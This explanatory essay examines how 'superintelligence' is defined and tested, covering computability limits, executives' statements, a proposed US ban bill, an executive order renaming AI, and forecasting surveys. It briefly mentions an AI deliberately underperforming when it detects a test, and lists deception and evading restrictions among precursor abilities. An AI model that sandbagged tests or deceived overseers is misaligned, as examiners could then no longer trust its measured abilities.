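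The paper also proves that a system two levels below superintelligence will reach it in a finite time, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the system's lead in every family keeps growing by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources until it is large enough. Someone who doubts that AI will surpass experts at everything will also doubt that assumption. Nobody has yet used the scale on a real system, because the paper describes the tasks but doesn't supply them.

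### What a program's code can reveal

Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, limits how far an examiner can rely on reading a machine's program instead of testing the machine. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure, even with unlimited time, can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property.

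If at least one superintelligent program, S, exists, no procedure can always determine from a program's code whether it is superintelligent. Suppose there were such a procedure. For any other program, P, we could write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result and then behaves exactly like S. If P eventually stops, the new program is superintelligent. If P runs forever, the new program never answers anything, so it isn't superintelligent. Applying the procedure to the new program would therefore show whether P ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

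Alfonseca and colleagues concluded in 2021 that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is superintelligent, or whether it is safe. Fox (2024) partly disagrees in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He finds that Rice's theorem can't in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so deciding whether machines are intelligent isn't necessarily impossible, and much depends on how one defines the trait.

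For example, under the argument above, a program that waits a billion years for P to stop and then answers brilliantly counts as superintelligent. That program would fail under a definition with a time limit, such as Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI. The procedure would then no longer show whether P ever stops, so this proof wouldn't work. For a fixed list of tasks with a time limit and a reliable way to mark the answers, running the program always shows whether it passes.

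Even where the theorem does apply, examiners can still gather plenty of evidence about a machine. The theorem rules out a method that is always right about every possible program, but an examiner usually wants to know about one particular machine and can accept a small chance of error. Programmers, for example, can prove that many of their own programs will stop, even though they can't decide this for every possible program.

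Testing can give strong evidence that a system is reliable. If a system fails 1% of tasks of some kind, its chance of passing 300 randomly chosen ones in a row is only about 5%. After 300 successes, an examiner can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but only for tasks like those in the test. A system that passes every test of bridge design may still be hopeless at comforting a child.

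Examiners also have to set tasks that are hard enough. Genewein and colleagues say that people given an ASI certainly wouldn't recognise it if they gave it only mundane tasks. A machine might also do badly on purpose if it could tell that it was being tested. It is much harder for a machine to pretend to have an ability it lacks when the results are easy to check. For example, it can't produce a valid proof of a theorem without being able to prove it or copying someone who can.

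## How companies, campaigners, forecasters and governments use the word

What people mean by "superintelligence" tends to depend on their purpose, which usually isn't to measure it. Companies want to describe what they are building, campaigners want to stop superintelligence from being built, forecasters want to predict when it will arrive, and governments want to promote or regulate it.

### What the companies mean

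Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025. He wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight" and described what it would do for its owner, such as helping them reach their goals and "be a better friend to those you care about", but he didn't define it. An ordinary person could give much of this help, so the description doesn't establish how intelligent the machine has to be.

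Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, uses the same word for something more alarming. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes his recent warning that people would struggle to control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Without a scale for intelligence, "1000x smarter" has no clear meaning, but Wang is obviously worried about something far more capable than any person. Zuckerberg may have the same machine in mind and be describing its purpose rather than its dangers.

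Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025) for AI that always serves people and stays within limits. He says such systems would "tend towards the domain specific". One of his examples is a medical superintelligence that diagnoses the full range of illnesses at expert level. Most researchers' definitions would exclude it because it works in only one field and only has to match the experts there. Suleyman's motive is sensible, since a narrow system may be easier to control, but he is arguably using the word "superintelligence" for something else.

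OpenAI's leaders came closer to the usual meaning in *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), which describes superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so a superintelligence in OpenAI's sense would have to be far more capable than a system that already does so.

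Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a much lower standard on the company's podcast in June 2025. He said that a system able to discover new science by itself, or greatly increase people's ability to do so, would almost by definition feel like superintelligence to him. The second criterion is broad enough to include the microscope. The first also seems to include the AI systems that settled famous mathematical problems in 2026, if mathematics counts as science. Altman was talking informally, so it would be unfair to treat his remark as a careful definition, but it makes invention the deciding quality, which few other company statements do.

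### The country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that "AGI" was imprecise and had gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". He gave a more detailed description than the other executives. Powerful AI, he wrote, is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It works on its own for days or weeks, asking for clarification as needed, and thinks and acts about 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Its owner can run millions of copies, which Amodei sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

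| Who | Speed | Breadth | Invention | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Suleyman | Not named | Often one field | Not named | Not named |
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | Not named | More than AGI | Not named | Not named |
| Altman, 2025 | Not named | Not named | New science | Not named |
| Amodei | 10–100 times human | Most relevant fields | Theorems and novels | Knowing when to ask |

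Good judgement hardly appears in these descriptions, although Bostrom listed wisdom in 1998. Amodei describes a machine that asks for clarification when necessary, which is a useful but small part of judgement. Suleyman writes a good deal about keeping AI under human control, but an AI can obey people without having good judgement.

People could disagree about whether Amodei's country counts as a superintelligence, partly because the question could be about one genius or the whole country. A single copy would fail Good's definition, which requires superiority in all intellectual activities. It might fail Bostrom's 2014 definition too, because Amodei's "most relevant fields" is weaker than Bostrom's "virtually all". Amodei also doesn't specify how much smarter than a Nobel laureate each copy has to be.

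The whole country is a much stronger candidate for superintelligence. A million copies working ten times as fast as people would do as much work in a year as ten million researchers. UNESCO estimated that the world had about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, and very few of them were Nobel laureates. The country would therefore seem to meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, which has to far outperform any existing group across many very general domains.

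Amodei expects slow experiments to hold back his "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but he still predicts that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That tenfold speed-up would just meet the time limit in Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI, at least in biology. Amodei's comparison is with the whole field's expected progress, which is harder to beat than a group of experts with the technology of 2010.

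Someone who reserves "superintelligence" for minds that think in ways people can't would object that the country of a million geniuses is only a large amount of AGI, because each member still thinks like a human genius. The objection matters for deciding whether people could follow the country's reasoning, but less for deciding whether it could transform medicine or defeat an army, because numbers and speed could be enough for either.

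### From a petition to a criminal law

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A U.S. Senate (2026) draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres quoted the call and named the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the statement's supporters.

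The description requires breadth but doesn't mention speed, judgement or invention. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. The ambiguity matters a great deal in a criminal law but not much in a petition, because people can agree that something is too dangerous to build without agreeing on the exact threshold.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a law in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the development of advanced AI until new safety rules are in place, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. People who break it could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, give two ways for a system to count as superintelligent:

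- It shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The Associated Press report published in Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says instead that a system has to exceed human ability. Under the summary's wording, a machine that only equals people counts as superintelligent, though most researchers would call it AGI. This difference matters less in practice than it seems to, because AI systems' abilities are so uneven that hardly any system will exactly match people across a broad range of tasks. A regulator would have more trouble deciding which people to use for comparison and how many domains make a broad range.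 Today's best models probably qualify if a system has to beat the median person in 60% of domains, but probably don't if it has to beat the best specialist in 95%.

The phrase about easy modification adds another difficulty, because a regulator would have to judge what a model could do after easy improvements. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted set-up than with the standard one, so anyone who tested it only with the standard set-up would have underestimated it.

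The second route to superintelligence resembles the draft treaty's definition, which is based on the ability to destroy humanity. That criterion makes sense in a law about danger, since a system could be disastrous without having unrelated skills such as writing poetry. But nobody can safely test whether a machine could overthrow a government, so an examiner would have to test parts of the task, such as hacking and persuasion, and estimate whether the machine could combine them.

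### Banning something before it exists

A regulator enforcing a ban on development also can't wait until a finished machine outperforms people. The Sanders–Casar bill tries to solve this by banning any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

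Examiners could test for some of these abilities now, which they can't do for superintelligence. But the list may cover far more than its sponsors intend. For example, a poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, even though it can't do anything else to them. A court might well decide that Congress didn't mean to include poker programs, but a developer who could go to prison would want to know that before a case reached court.

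Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises the same objection about more capable systems. Any one of the listed precursors is enough for a ban, and the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another precursor. If they are right, the bill would outlaw AI that already exists.

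The magazine opposes the bill, but this argument is strong because it relies on the sponsors' own description. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, which is consistent with banning the most advanced ones. A supporter could accept that the ban covers some current models and think it should. But they would then be defending a ban on dangerous AI, and the word "superintelligence" in the title would be misleading.

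A regulator would also have to turn "greatly accelerate" into a number. *Reason* cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models had been improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic would have a banned system if the threshold were a doubling of the rate, but not if it were a tenfold increase. Legislators could set the figure in the law, but METR or a similar group would still have to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI.

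A law can avoid some of these problems if its requirements don't depend on the word "superintelligence". Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to a federal testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The programme would also help Congress assess whether AI could reach superintelligence. An official could therefore order the tests without first deciding whether the system was superintelligent.

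The draft treaty uses another substitute, limits on the computing power used for training. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can assess wisdom. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a model needs. At the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that needed slightly more than the limit this year would need only about 1/27 as much in three years. The limit would therefore have to fall over time to keep restricting the same models.

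Both substitutes give officials something they can check, but neither settles what superintelligence is. They work like a speed limit, which police can enforce without first proving that a particular driver was dangerous.

### The US government renames AI

President Donald Trump gave "superintelligence" a much broader meaning in September 2026. He told the UN General Assembly that he would use the word for AI because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to *Roll Call*. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the name was already a technical term for something else.

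On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House), after a summit with technology executives, who made a separate "SI accord" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials.

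The order justifies the change by saying that today's systems do far more than people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" first appeared, and that they open up new forms of creativity. Those reasons would support calling some systems superintelligent, but the order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

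A simple program that recommends films meets this definition. People give it the objective of finding films that customers will watch, and its recommendations affect what customers see on a screen. It doesn't have to recommend films well. The definition has no comparison with people, no required margin and no minimum range of tasks, so it includes systems far below the human level as well as systems far above it.

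The president can tell officials which words to use, and the order stipulates this meaning, so the film program isn't a counterexample in the usual sense. The reasoning is still odd, because the order praises the most advanced systems and then gives their new title to all the others.

The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. The order therefore doesn't extend federal law to any new technology. The firm warns that federal language may diverge from the terms in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

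The order also requires Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose wording for a federal law that would set a permanent definition, including possible changes to the current definition of AI. Stanciuc reported that Kratsios had 60 days, which put the deadline at 28 November. If Congress adopted a new definition, it could affect legal duties.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with an order that state agencies keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government adopts. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that from next year Congress won't call AI "SI" unless it is a large language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's version keeps a threshold for using the name, which the federal executive order removes.

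Giella found that federal agencies have mostly complied but often mix the terms. The State Department calls its Pax Silica supply-chain agreement a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times later on the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, and six of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Some of this mixing is probably not disobedience, since researchers may have named their projects before the order.

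Trump has said that people who still say "artificial intelligence" are "the enemy". In early December he said "super" was much more accurate than "artificial", but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super". The White House is promoting a children's competition to explore super intelligence, while Sanders wants to make developing superintelligence a crime. Voters who see only the headlines may confuse the two meanings, though a court could distinguish them by reading the definition in each document.

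### How definitions move forecasts

Under the executive order's definition, superintelligence existed by the 1990s, because websites were already recommending films then. Forecasters use much stricter definitions, but the dates they predict for its arrival still differ enormously.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Its forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It had asked a panel in April and May when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

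Beating top experts is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, yet it has the earlier date. The two forecasts can both be right because the institute asked about "every" such occupation, while the AI Futures Project asked about "virtually all" tasks. Suppose there are 200 occupations, and by the end of 2027 AI beats the top experts in 199 of them, but in the last one, perhaps psychotherapy, it doesn't overtake a 90th-percentile professional until 2050.

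The panel also gave its dates on the assumption that the milestone comes this century. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that it won't, a median of 2050 under that assumption means only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their overall median would be later than 2050.

Forecasters' opinions also changed between the spring and November. Before the update, even the AI Futures Project member who expected the earliest date gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. If the panel's median also moved a year or two earlier, it would still be in the late 2040s, though the panel's views may have shifted by more.

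The AI Futures Project's forecasters disagree even when the definition and the date are the same, with estimates ranging from 35% to 65%. Nobody appears to have asked them and the panel the same question on the same day, so it isn't possible to say how much of the gap between the groups comes from opinion and how much from the word "every".

Older surveys separate these effects better. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

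| What changed | What stayed the same | Difference in the 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| "Tasks" became "occupations" | The 2023 survey | 69 years |
| The survey year, from 2022 to 2023 | The question about tasks | 13 years, from 2060 to 2047 |
| Experts or superforecasters | The question and dates of the 2026 panel | 3 years |

The 69-year difference is surprising because an occupation consists of tasks. A machine that could do every task better should be able to do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Although the two milestones are nearly the same, the wording may have led people to imagine a single exercise when they read "task" and a surgeon's whole working life when they read "occupation".

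The three-year difference in the table compares only the middle forecast in each group, and individual members may disagree by decades. The surveys also can't show how large each effect would be today, when the evidence is changing so quickly. But they show that changing a question's wording can shift a forecast more than a year of AI news can, so a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive means little without the exact question.
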